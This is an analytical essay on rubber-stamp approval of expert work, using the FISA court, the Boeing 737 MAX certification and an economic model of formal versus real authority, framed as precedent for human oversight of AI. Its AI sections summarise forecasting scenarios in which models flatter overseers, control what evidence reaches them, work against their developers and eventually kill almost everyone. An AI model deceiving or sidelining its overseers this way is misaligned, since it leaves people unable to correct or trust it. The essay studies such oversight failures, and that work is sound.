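# When overseers approve expert work they cannot evaluate: institutional precedents and what they imply for deference to AI

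## The right to decide and control over the decision

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overturn a decision, and real authority is effective control over it. In large organisations, a board, regulator or minister often holds the right to decide, while the specialists who draft the proposal settle most of its content. Social scientists have written about this gap for a century. AI forecasters have recently taken it up too, because several of them expect the leaders of AI companies, and perhaps of governments, to keep the right to decide after AI systems have begun to make the decisions.

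*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sketches how that might look. Daniel Kokotajlo posted it for comment in March 2026. In its scenario, set in July 2028, a US "Oversight Committee" commands an army of superintelligent AI systems called Safer-4, whose governing document requires them to obey the Committee. Safer-4 has nonetheless negotiated a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and put it into effect, and nobody on the Committee objects. Members' past objections only caused delay, because each time Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they were persuaded and approved the plan.

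### The scene and its source

Kokotajlo's scene comes from *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with Alexander and colleagues in 2025, and the original is more complicated than his retelling. In the original, the US government creates the Committee in October 2027 as a joint body of company leaders and officials, after a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the leading company's best model may be working against it. The story splits into two endings on a 6–4 vote. In the ending where the Committee votes to slow down, it becomes a group of ten to twenty people, including the President, and any change to the AI's governing document needs the full Committee's consent.

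By June 2028 American and Chinese diplomats are holding a summit at which they keep up the formalities while the AIs steer the talks on both sides. In July the two AIs strike a bargain directly with each other. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, and both governments agree to the treaty. The original therefore does show humans consenting to a treaty that machines negotiated, but its account of those months never shows the Committee objecting and then being persuaded. That detail seems to be the 2026 post's addition.

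People also make some of the decisions in the original. In February 2028 an earlier system, Safer-3, sets out three strategies towards China, and the President, after consulting his advisers and the Committee, chooses to race for victory rather than seek a deal. In March the Committee argues about who may use the AI in the coming election and gives both major parties equal access, partly from principle and partly because some members might otherwise blow the whistle. Unlike with the treaty, the members had their own interests and opinions on these matters and hardly needed a superhuman analyst to form them.

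In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the company's staff are at first sceptical of an earlier model's strategic advice, but become less so as it builds up a good record on short-term decisions. Its habit of telling people what they want to hear still limits its use on decisions whose effects are hard to judge. A few months later, with the next model, the staff's relationship to the AIs is roughly that of the company's board to the company. This route to deference is plausible and slightly worrying, since a good record on decisions whose results appear within weeks is weak evidence of good judgment about treaties. *AI 2027* describes much of its content as guesswork, and it shows what some well-informed forecasters expect rather than how real committees behave.

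### Who decides at the garage

A mechanic inspects a woman's car, tells her that the brake discs are worn and hands her a work order, which she signs. She is the *approver*, the person or body whose consent the work requires. The mechanic is the *expert staff*, those who prepare the analysis or proposal that the approver signs, whether inside or outside the approver's organisation. She has the formal authority, but if she cannot tell a worn disc from a sound one, the mechanic has most of the real authority.

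The economists Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions, which they trace to who holds the information. The factors they list as affecting how much real authority subordinates get include overload, lenient rules, urgency, the subordinate's reputation and the number of superiors. A customer who is late for work and has used the same garage for ten years meets several of these conditions. Giving way to an expert need not be a mistake, because Aghion and Tirole also point out that a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, which gives the superior something in return for the lost control.

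Whether signing without reading is a mistake depends heavily on *congruence* (α in the formal model below), the degree to which the option the experts prefer also serves the approver. A mechanic on a fixed salary who would replace the same discs on his own car has high congruence with the customer, while one who earns a commission on parts has less. When congruence is high enough, signing without reading is a sensible way to save time.

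Oversight is *nominal* when the approver keeps formal authority but has little effect on the decision, either directly or through what the experts expect her to refuse. Suppose a mechanic leaves an expensive extra off the work order because he remembers that the customer turned it down last year. She signs without reading the order, but her earlier refusal has still lowered the bill. A customer who would have paid for anything would also have signed, so a high approval rate alone does little to show whether oversight is nominal.

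She could also get an *independent check*, which is a test of the experts' work by someone who does not depend on them for data, pay or promotion. A second garage that takes the wheels off and measures the discs would qualify. A friend who knows about cars but only reads the first mechanic's notes would not, because the friend depends on that mechanic for data.

The sociologist Max Weber described the political version of this predicament long before economists modelled it. His account of bureaucracy appeared posthumously in *Economy and Society* (1921–22). Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, put at its core a professional, disciplined and rule-bound hierarchy of officials who have specific competences and hold their posts on merit. Such a body is useful to a ruler but also hard to direct. In the English selection *From Max Weber* (1946), Weber argues that the political master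 faces trained officials as an amateur faces experts. He thought this true of a monarch, a parliament, and even a people with the power to dismiss its officials, and he observed that officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know to themselves.

Weber's point concerns knowledge and leaves open whether the officials want anything different from what their master wants. An amateur master with loyal and capable officials may be governing quite well, but is badly placed to find out whether that is so, because the facts come from the same officials.

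### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

Kokotajlo's post distinguishes two kinds of handoff to AI. *Decision-handoff* means letting AI systems decide, openly or in practice, even if a human still signs off. *Trust-handoff* means putting AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm if they chose to. Both can happen on a small scale. A programmer who accepts whatever code an AI suggests, unless it looks insane within two seconds, has handed off decisions about the code. If the AI could also have hidden security holes in the code without the programmer noticing, the programmer has handed off trust, even after choosing every feature personally.

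Trust-handoff without decision-handoff is easier to picture than the reverse. In *AI 2027*, trust-handoff happens around September 2027, when a model called Agent-4 helps run the company's network security while designing its own successor. From then on, Agent-4 could probably put the humans on a path to losing control, yet for months executives and politicians keep arguing with one another and issuing orders, which the AIs obey. In the reverse case, AIs would make all the important decisions under monitoring so good that they could not seize power even if they tried. Kokotajlo admits that this is hard to imagine, and he treats decision-handoff as the more intense step and usually the later one.

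An analogy in the same post illustrates congruence. A nonprofit's board is choosing a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and scheme to remove its members, which is a problem of trust. Another would never do that and would obey every instruction, but has different values or a bigger appetite for risk, and would lead the organisation somewhere the board never intended. The board can be right to trust the second candidate and still be wrong to let that person decide. The same holds for an honest and obedient AI system whose goals differ slightly from those of the people it serves.

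According to the post, decision-handoff has happened when an outsider can predict events better by studying the adviser than by studying the person with formal authority. In its example, a child king trusts his Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes would do better to study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

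The test is useful because it does not rely on who signs the decision, and an outsider could in principle apply it to a regulator or a defence ministry. It has two weaknesses. If king and vizier want the same things, studying either gives the same forecast, so the test cannot separate them. And a vizier who never proposes what the king would refuse is already anticipating the king's views, so an outsider who predicts well by studying the vizier may unknowingly be detecting the king's influence. The post treats handoff as a matter of degree. At one end is an autonomous drone with no human in the loop during combat; towards the other are AIs that need the approval of people who hold strong views and work hard at the question. Far enough in that direction, Kokotajlo says, it is no longer a handoff.

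One commenter on the draft found both terms slippery. A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, but nobody would normally say that shareholders have "handed off trust" to them, because employees have such strong incentives not to. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight exists and how well the checks are designed. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and agreed that the concepts ought to be easier to measure. Another reader described a president who makes every decision himself but bases them all on briefings written by an AI, and suggested that this is decision-handoff in disguise. The president is in the same position as Weber's amateur. This is probably the most common form of the problem in human institutions, where experts seldom take a decision away from anyone and usually just supply the information behind it.

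Some of this literature uses "deference" more narrowly. Greenblatt and Stastny (2026), in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, use it to mean having AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better-aligned successors, managing outside risks, and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, the humans also use and trust the AI for everything and no longer have control, meaning that a badly misaligned AI would put them in serious trouble. Both conditions are matters of degree, so a company might defer on some tasks and keep humans on others. In a comment on Kokotajlo's draft, one of the pair equated this deference with roughly 100% decision-handoff, at least for safety work within an AI company.

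Even full deference, on this definition, leaves formal authority with people. Greenblatt and Stastny want the AIs to keep obeying some group of humans and being honest with them, and they want humans to settle the long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. They also consider letting humans keep the ultimate strategic decisions, with AI advice, but doubt that this would notably lower the standard the AIs have to meet. If they are right, final human approval does little to make up for poor work by the AIs.

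An *AI-deference scenario* is a forecast in which people keep formal authority while AI systems make the important decisions in practice. Its proponents do not generally expect anyone to announce the change. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a 2026 scenario written as a recommendation, but the alignment roadmap that accompanies it includes a guess about what companies will actually do. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the guess is that companies will probably never hand off deliberately and will keep building more capable systems until humans are too slow to follow. The roadmap also predicts that companies will hand off too late because of a misplaced wish to stay in the loop. Kokotajlo's post similarly predicts that they will hand off decisions too late, though it expects them to hand off trust too early. The forecast therefore includes a period when humans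 can still slow things down, which means they keep some real authority during it.

### What a precedent has to answer

How much a human precedent can tell us about such a forecast depends on whether the approver had any effect on the decision, whether the results were bad, and whether the approver could have taken back control. People tend to conflate these questions, as if an approver's lack of influence implied a disaster, or the reverse.

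The two endings of *AI 2027* show why overseers' effect on decisions should be judged separately from the results. In the ending where the Committee votes to carry on, the model Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions by 2028, and the authorities almost always grant it. Formally, this is much like the Committee's relation to Safer-4 in the other ending. But Agent-5's goals differ from its overseers', it controls which evidence reaches them, and the story ends with the AIs killing almost everyone. Safer-4 does roughly what its overseers want, and the treaty gives both countries practically everything they asked for. Oversight is weak in both endings, and the outcomes differ because of the congruence between Safer-4's goals and its overseers'.

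Taking back control depends on having another way to get the work done. When the Committee in the slowdown ending turns against Agent-4, the company can shut it down partly because an older model can carry on the work. People can also take over if they have kept the skill. Cleo Nardo, in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026), thinks that AIs might later hand decisions back to humans, and that societies should therefore keep their decision-making institutions. A commenter there replied that this is probably not enough. Reviewing someone else's options exercises less judgment than producing them, so an institution can formally survive while its members lose the ability to do the work, and the loss stays hidden as long as the AIs perform well. This argument is not yet a finding, but it can be tested against long-running human arrangements.

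The human cases are the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, bank supervisors' acceptance of banks' own risk models, central bank committees' votes with staff forecasts in front of them, and American presidents' and defence secretaries' approval of a nuclear war plan written by military officers. In each case, the approver had a recognised right to refuse, the experts knew far more than the approver, and enough of the record is public to show who proposed what. The comparison also includes soldiers who approve targets chosen by machines and people who approve AI-written code and research, where the expert is increasingly a machine.

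Several of these cases are well known because they failed. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, investigators examined the regulator's dealings with Boeing in detail. An aircraft that went through similar procedures and flew safely for thirty years gets no such inquiry. These cases can therefore show how approval loses its content, but not how often that happens. Central bank committees help a little, since they meet on a schedule and keep minutes whether or not anything has gone wrong. Nominal oversight may also be a good deal more common than the famous failures suggest, because when the experts want what the approver wants, it gives nobody a reason to investigate.

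## Why an uninformed superior approves, and what approval rates can show

Aghion and Tirole's small mathematical model of a superior who signs without reading shows when losing control leaves her worse off and when it leaves her better off.

### A superior, a subordinate and one project

In the model, a superior (the approver) and a subordinate (the expert) have at least three possible projects, which all look alike at first, and can carry out one or none. The superior's favourite would bring her a gain of B, and the subordinate's favourite would bring him a gain of b, perhaps because the work is easier or better for his career. Doing nothing brings both zero, and some projects are so bad that neither person would pick a project at random.

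Each then tries to find out what the projects are worth. She learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and he does the same with probability e. Raising these probabilities takes effort, which costs her g(E), and he has a cost function of his own. If she finds out, she picks her favourite, whatever he recommends. If only he finds out, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, and she approves it. If neither finds out, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

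EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The middle term is what the superior expects to gain from approving proposals she cannot evaluate. It equals the probability that the subordinate knows and she does not, multiplied by the average value to her of what he proposes.

The superior and the subordinate each increase their effort until the burden of a little more equals the expected benefit. She stops where (1 − αe)B = g′(E), with g′ measuring the burden of the last bit of effort. If α or e is high, she can expect a decent proposal anyway and has less reason to look for herself. He stops where (1 − E)b = g′(e), with g′ now measuring his own burden. His effort benefits him only when she has not informed herself, because otherwise she chooses her own favourite, so he tries less when she checks more.

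For example, suppose B and b both equal 1, her cost is kE²/2 and his is e²/2. A higher k means learning is harder for her, for instance because she has too much else to do. His condition then becomes e = 1 − E, and substituting that into hers gives E = (1 − α)/(k − α).

| Congruence α | Her cost k | She learns (E) | He learns (e) | Her payoff | Share of his proposals she approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
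| 0.8 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 93% |

The last column uses a special case from the paper, in which α is the probability that both people favour the same project. The superior turns down a proposal only if she is informed and their favourites differ, which happens with probability E(1 − α). Quadratic costs simplify the paper's model, in which Aghion and Tirole assume that the cost of extra effort becomes infinite as the probability of learning approaches one, so that nobody is ever sure to learn. That assumption isn't needed here because every probability in the table is below one.

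When k rises from 2 to 10, the superior nearly stops learning anything and the subordinate works harder. She gains from this when congruence is high, because his favourite project is then almost as good for her as her own. In this example she breaks even at a congruence of about 0.39, and below that she loses because his extra effort goes into projects that do little for her.

With α at 0.8, her payoff would be highest, at 0.80, if she never looked. Aghion and Tirole point out that she cannot credibly promise this, since a superior with spare time will be tempted to look. A heavy workload would keep her from looking more reliably than a promise. They conclude that a firm always benefits from giving its managers somewhat more subordinates than they can supervise properly.

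I would not rely heavily on that conclusion outside the work the model describes, the search for good new projects. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with models of monitoring, in which everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. In those models, more checking makes the subordinate behave better. Oversight of expert work usually involves both kinds of problem. An engineer has to find a good design, where interference may reduce her initiative, and report the test results truthfully, where checking can only help.

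In the model, experts also have a motive for the secrecy Weber observed in officials. Suppose the subordinate could hand over notes that would make it easier for the superior to learn. He gains from doing so only if the share of b he gets from her favourite project is larger than e. In the special case behind the table, that share equals α, and e is larger than α in all four rows. Even the expert with α at 0.8, whose interests match hers fairly well, would slightly prefer to keep his notes to himself.

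### Overload, urgency, reputation and several superiors

As in the table, a superior overloaded with subordinates gives each one less attention, so each gains real authority. She then approves some projects that she would have rejected had she understood them.

The paper calculates the effect of urgency separately. A project brings in a fixed amount every week until it goes out of date, but nothing while the superior is still checking. If later weeks count as much as earlier ones, she should approve at once whenever α/(1 − α) is at least hT, where h is her weekly chance of learning the truth when she starts checking and T is the number of weeks for which the project will be useful. If h is 10% and α is 0.8, she should approve unread any project with a useful life of up to 40 weeks. If α is 0.2, the limit is two and a half weeks. Even a conscientious superior therefore checks cursorily when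 the deadline is short. Aghion and Tirole add that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have little choice but to accept it.

A superior may also deliberately refrain from overruling her subordinates. If she deals with a long series of them, she may want a reputation for overruling only proposals that would actually harm her, because that keeps subordinates motivated. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since she knows that the proposal she approves is not her favourite, but the two look the same in the approval record.

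The effects of having several superiors are less predictable. If the superiors share the gains as equal partners, each has less reason to check the proposal and may hope that another will. With quadratic checking costs, adding partners therefore reduces checking overall. But if each partner can check a little at almost no cost and a lot only at great cost, adding partners improves checking. When the superiors disagree, the expert may be able to exploit their disagreement, but a veto also becomes more likely.

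### When signing blind stops being sensible

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the uninformed superior approves because she expects the subordinate's favourite project to be better for her than no project. They ensure this by assuming that α is greater than zero. Without that assumption, the argument can fail even if most proposals are good. Suppose nine proposals in ten bring her 0.8 each and the tenth leaves her 10 worse off. Approving everything would then lose her 0.28 per proposal on average, so she would do better to refuse whatever she cannot check.

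The superior may have a better option, which Aghion and Tirole describe in a footnote. In their example, three projects are worth considering, and one of them would harm her. She does not know which, but she can announce that she will approve nothing until the subordinate shows her that his proposal is not the harmful one. She can thus use her formal authority to get information from him without finding the best project or fully understanding his proposal.

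The trick depends on what the paper calls hard information, which an approver can verify as soon as she sees it. The customer at the garage cannot judge brakes, but she can refuse to sign until the mechanic holds a gauge to the disc and shows her the minimum thickness stamped on it. If he can only offer his opinion, threatening to refuse achieves little, because a mechanic with a bad proposal will give the same assurance as one with a good one. She then has to sign on trust or refuse everything. So when an approver knows less than the experts, much depends on whether they can prove to her the few things that matter most, and whether she insists that they do.

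### Refusals that never happen

The table gives some reason to doubt that counting refusals measures an approver's influence. Its highest approval rate, 99.6%, goes with the superior's best result. Her worst result goes with a rate of 93%, lower than the 97% of the superior who checks more and has a congruent subordinate. Approval rates reflect both how much the superior knows and how far the two sides agree, without separating the two.

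The subordinate in the model also proposes his favourite project every time, even if his superior is likely to turn it down, whereas real experts learn what their superiors will accept. Aghion and Tirole mention counting overrulings as a way to measure real authority, but warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship by subordinates who don't propose projects they know will be rejected. This self-censorship is *anticipated refusal*, as when the mechanic left the expensive extra off the work order.

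If a committee would refuse a fifth of the proposals its staff would like to make, and the staff know which ones and submit only the rest, it approves 100% of what it sees, just like a committee that would sign anything. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs to know what the staff would have proposed to someone else, or at least what their early drafts looked like.

### The surveillance court

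Both kinds of count exist for one approver, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress created the court in 1978 to decide whether federal agencies may secretly monitor people in foreign intelligence cases. Its eleven members are ordinary federal judges who take turns on duty. Typically, an FBI agent swears to the facts, Justice Department lawyers draft the application, a senior department official approves it, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target does not take part and normally never learns of the application.

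From 1979 to 2012 the agencies made 33,900 requests and the judges refused eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. Many critics took this as proof that the court was a rubber stamp. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argues that the rate proves very little, because the government chooses which requests to submit and has reason to leave out those likely to fail. Applications take time, losing embarrasses lawyers who appear repeatedly before the same few judges, and those lawyers can predict fairly well how the court will rule.

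Other one-sided proceedings produce similar figures. Courts approved 99.93% of some 50,000 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, as Clarke also reports, and 760 of 763 requests for delayed-notice search warrants in one year. Clarke concedes that one could credibly object that all of these proceedings are rubber stamps, but the fault would then lie with hearing only one side rather than with this court in particular.

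Little was known about what happens before the official decision until Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described it in two letters to the Senate. The government normally has to submit a near-final draft of its application at least a week ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the duty judge. The judge forms a provisional view, which the lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing or give up. The annual approval figures counted only final applications, so they left out any draft that the government dropped after a discouraging phone call.

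Walton's staff, who had just begun to keep count, found that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013 underwent substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors. The official figures for the same year, which Lawfare cites, show 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, of which the court denied none and modified 34, or about 2%. The two counts cover different periods and categories, but most of the gap comes from different definitions of a modification.

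Walton was defending his court when he gave the higher figure, and he admitted that it can be a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it. The figure also combines applications to which the government only added information with applications for which the judge granted less power than the government wanted. I think it is good evidence that the judges affected what the government filed, but weak evidence of how much surveillance they prevented.

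### What the judges could not see

None of this helps much if the facts in the application are wrong. By law, the judge decides from the facts the applicant submits, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019) acknowledges that this can work only if the agency passes on all the relevant information it has. The order followed an investigation by Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General. He had examined four successful applications, from October 2016 to June 2017, to monitor Carter Page, who had worked on Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

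Horowitz (2019), in *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, told the Senate that the first application contained seven significant errors and omissions, and that the total had reached seventeen by the last. The claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election rested entirely on reports by Christopher Steele. In January 2017, Steele's main source gave the FBI team an account that raised serious doubts about those reports. The team did not tell the Justice Department's lawyers, and all three renewal applications omitted this information. All four applications also omitted that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.

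A careful judge could have sent any of these applications back with questions, but would have had little reason to ask about an interview that nobody had mentioned. The FBI supervisors, Justice Department lawyers and senior officials who approved the applications before the court did were not much better placed, because their information came mostly from the same case agents. Horowitz found that FBI managers repeatedly did not know or understand important facts about the problems. Each extra signature may have reassured the next person to sign without adding an independent check. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* quotes a letter in which the Justice Department later accepted that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause.

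The FBI's "Woods Procedures" are meant to turn an agent's word into hard information by requiring agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. The judges did not see these files, so the procedure depended on the FBI's own checking. Horowitz's office therefore examined 29 applications unrelated to Page. Four of the files were missing, and the other 25 all contained errors or poorly supported facts, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst case (Gordon, 2020). The office said it had no confidence that the FBI was following its own policy (KPBS, 2020).

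The final audit found less alarming consequences. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2021) counted over 400 breaches of the procedure in the 29 applications, but the Justice Department judged only four of the inaccuracies to be material, meaning that they could have affected the court's decision. Among the more than 7,000 applications that the court authorised between January 2015 and March 2020, the Inspector General found 183 with missing or incomplete files, or under 3%. On this evidence, the Page applications were much worse than usual.

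There is still some reason for caution. The Justice Department, whose lawyers had drafted the applications, decided which errors were material. Comparing an application with its file shows whether its statements have support, but it is a poor way to discover what the agents left out. An agent could document every sentence and still give the judge a misleading picture, and the worst faults in the Page applications were omissions.

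### Who would raise the alarm

An approver who cannot inspect everything may be able to rely on complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that the US Congress supervises federal agencies this way, and that people who saw few inspections had wrongly concluded that Congress was neglecting the job. They distinguished between "police patrols" and "fire alarms". MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the article describe police patrols as active, centralised and costly, with Congress reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agencies, including access to information, and steps in when they complain.

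Fire alarms can make anticipated refusal work even if the approver knows very little. An agency that expects injured parties to complain and Congress to listen has reason to behave well beforehand. Scholars disagree about how far this goes. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that assumes bureaucrats will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to abdicating, and another that assumes oversight is enough to prevent this. The answer probably differs between agencies. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that agency infractions were 18.5% less likely to recur if Congress had held a hearing on them, a real effect that still leaves most of the problem in place.

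A fire alarm needs somebody who notices the harm and can report it. When the police tap a suspect's phone in a criminal case, the evidence usually comes up at trial, where the defendant can attack the warrant. Horowitz told the Senate that foreign intelligence orders had never faced a later challenge of this kind from an opposing side. Almost no targets learn of the surveillance, so they can't complain about it. Yet the approval rates are nearly identical, at 99.93% for criminal wiretaps and 99.97% for foreign intelligence orders, so the rates alone don't show which system gives targets a chance to object.

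That left police patrols, and a thorough one takes a lot of work. For the Page inquiry, Horowitz's office examined more than a million documents, conducted over 170 interviews and wrote a 417-page report. The office belongs to the same department as the FBI, so it was not a complete outsider. But unlike the court, it had access to the FBI's records and to the people who had worked on the case, so it did not have to take the case agents' word for anything. No office could investigate every application this thoroughly, but it could investigate a small random sample, and agents who knew that might be more careful with all of them.

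### The court's record up to 2026

In 2015 Congress required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish its own annual figures. The office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* now covers every year from 2015 to 2025. The office counts from the government's draft applications, so its figures include changes made after a judge's questions and drafts the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them as written.

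The Department of Justice (2026) reported both counts for 2025 in one letter to Congress. The department counted 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all of them, modifying eight. The administrative office counted 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The court granted 157 of these without changes, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. So the court approved 100% of the final applications in the first count, but granted only 61% of the proposed applications in the second as the government first submitted them.

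The newer count supports the judges' defenders more than the old figures did. A former presiding judge of the court said in March 2026 that its members often push back and that it is no rubber stamp, according to MLex (2026). Because the methods differ, the newer count does not establish that the court has become stricter since Walton's figure of 24.4%. Some of the modifications may also be minor, and even a judge who substantially modifies an order can be relying on a false statement of fact.

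The number of applications has changed far more than the approval rate. The government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013 and 250 in 2025. The fall could have many causes, including changes in the law, technology and the FBI's priorities. But some of it may have come from agents and lawyers who stopped submitting weaker cases after the Page affair. If so, this would be the court's largest effect on surveillance in those years, and neither count would include it, because both start only once somebody sends a draft.

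## The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

In American aircraft certification, some of the people who approve a design work for the company that produced it, whereas the surveillance court's judges depend on the FBI for facts but do not work for it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Federal law lets the agency delegate the examining, testing and inspecting to qualified private individuals and organisations, including manufacturers under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Under this programme, Boeing has a unit of employees, called authorised representatives, who judge on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs comply with the agency's rules.

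The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this arrangement in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor was giving false readings. Several FAA certification engineers told investigators that they had not fully understood how MCAS worked until after the first crash.

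### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has far fewer people than Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and the office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. The MAX project alone produced more long documents than an office of that size could have checked line by line. Like the FAA, most countries' aviation authorities delegate some of this work because it gives them access to expertise they lack.

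The safety record is a good argument for delegation. By October 2019, US airlines had lost one passenger to an accident in more than ten years, and the five-year world average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control all contributed, so the record can't show that delegation makes aircraft safer, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that delegation is generally reckless. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays properly involved.

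In Aghion and Tirole's model, the case for delegation is also stronger when congruence is high, meaning that the overseer and the expert want similar outcomes. The FAA and Boeing both wanted a safe aircraft, since a crash is a disaster for Boeing too. But congruence can vary between decisions on the same project. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and Southwest Airlines, a key customer, wanted its 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Boeing therefore had a reason to prefer that nobody regard any part of the aircraft as new.

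The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on, including the acceptance of certification plans, which set out how the company will show that a system meets the rules. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 plans, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737*. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the initial share higher, at about 40%, and adds that delegating the plans does not seem to be common FAA practice. Boeing's representatives were thus accepting the company's proposals for what it would have to prove, as well as much of the evidence it offered as proof.

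### What the software was for

The MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit differently on the wing, which tends to tip the nose up in some conditions. This tendency matters near a stall, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Without a correction, the MAX risked failing the handling rules in steep, tightening turns at high speed.

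The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, supplied that help. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large, the software automatically swivelled the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft has two sensors that measure this angle, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one.

Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. The foreign and American reviewers disagreed. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to keep the aircraft in balance, but MCAS used it to change how heavy the control column felt, a use the regulations had never covered. The reviewers believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface a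 pilot moves by pulling on the column.

The Changed Product Rule, which covers updated designs, made such a demand less likely. It requires a manufacturer to show compliance only for the changed parts of an aircraft and the areas those changes affect. Many of the MAX documents were therefore revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them.

### How the analysis and the aircraft drifted apart

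The Inspector General of the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent department, published a timeline of the approval in June 2020. It shows that Boeing mentioned MCAS early but briefly, in two lines of text across 482 slides at a May 2012 meeting to familiarise the FAA with the aircraft (Insurance Journal, 2020). The FAA did not review the software in detail because Boeing indicated that it would seldom activate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

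In the same year, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, although it concedes that Boeing had no duty to share the result. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is harsher than the other inquiries', but it relies on Boeing's own records for these points.

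In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, they did so because calling it a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised representatives agreed. So the prospect of FAA scrutiny changed only how Boeing described the software. The prospect of refusal protects an approver only if she has some chance of noticing when experts relabel a proposal instead of dropping it.

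Gates, Miletich and colleagues report that Boeing gave the FAA a document describing an early design in which MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed as well. In March 2016, two senior managers of the MAX programme approved a redesign that allowed MCAS to act at low speed too and to move the stabiliser more than four times as far.

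Within hours of that decision, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA official responsible thought the software still worked as originally designed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the decision. Either way, the deletion removed a possible source of warning, because airline pilots had the best reason to complain about MCAS and now had no way of knowing that it existed.

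Boeing did not update its safety analysis when it changed the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had analysed failures for Revision C of the software's requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version after C. Boeing's engineers saw no need to redo the work because the company had decided that high speed was the critical case.

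The analysis also relied on an assumption about pilots, who were supposed to counter a false activation within four seconds, one to notice it and three to react. These numbers come from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no study that supported them, and they found the three-second figure in guidance dating back to 1968. At MCAS's speed of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move

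0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

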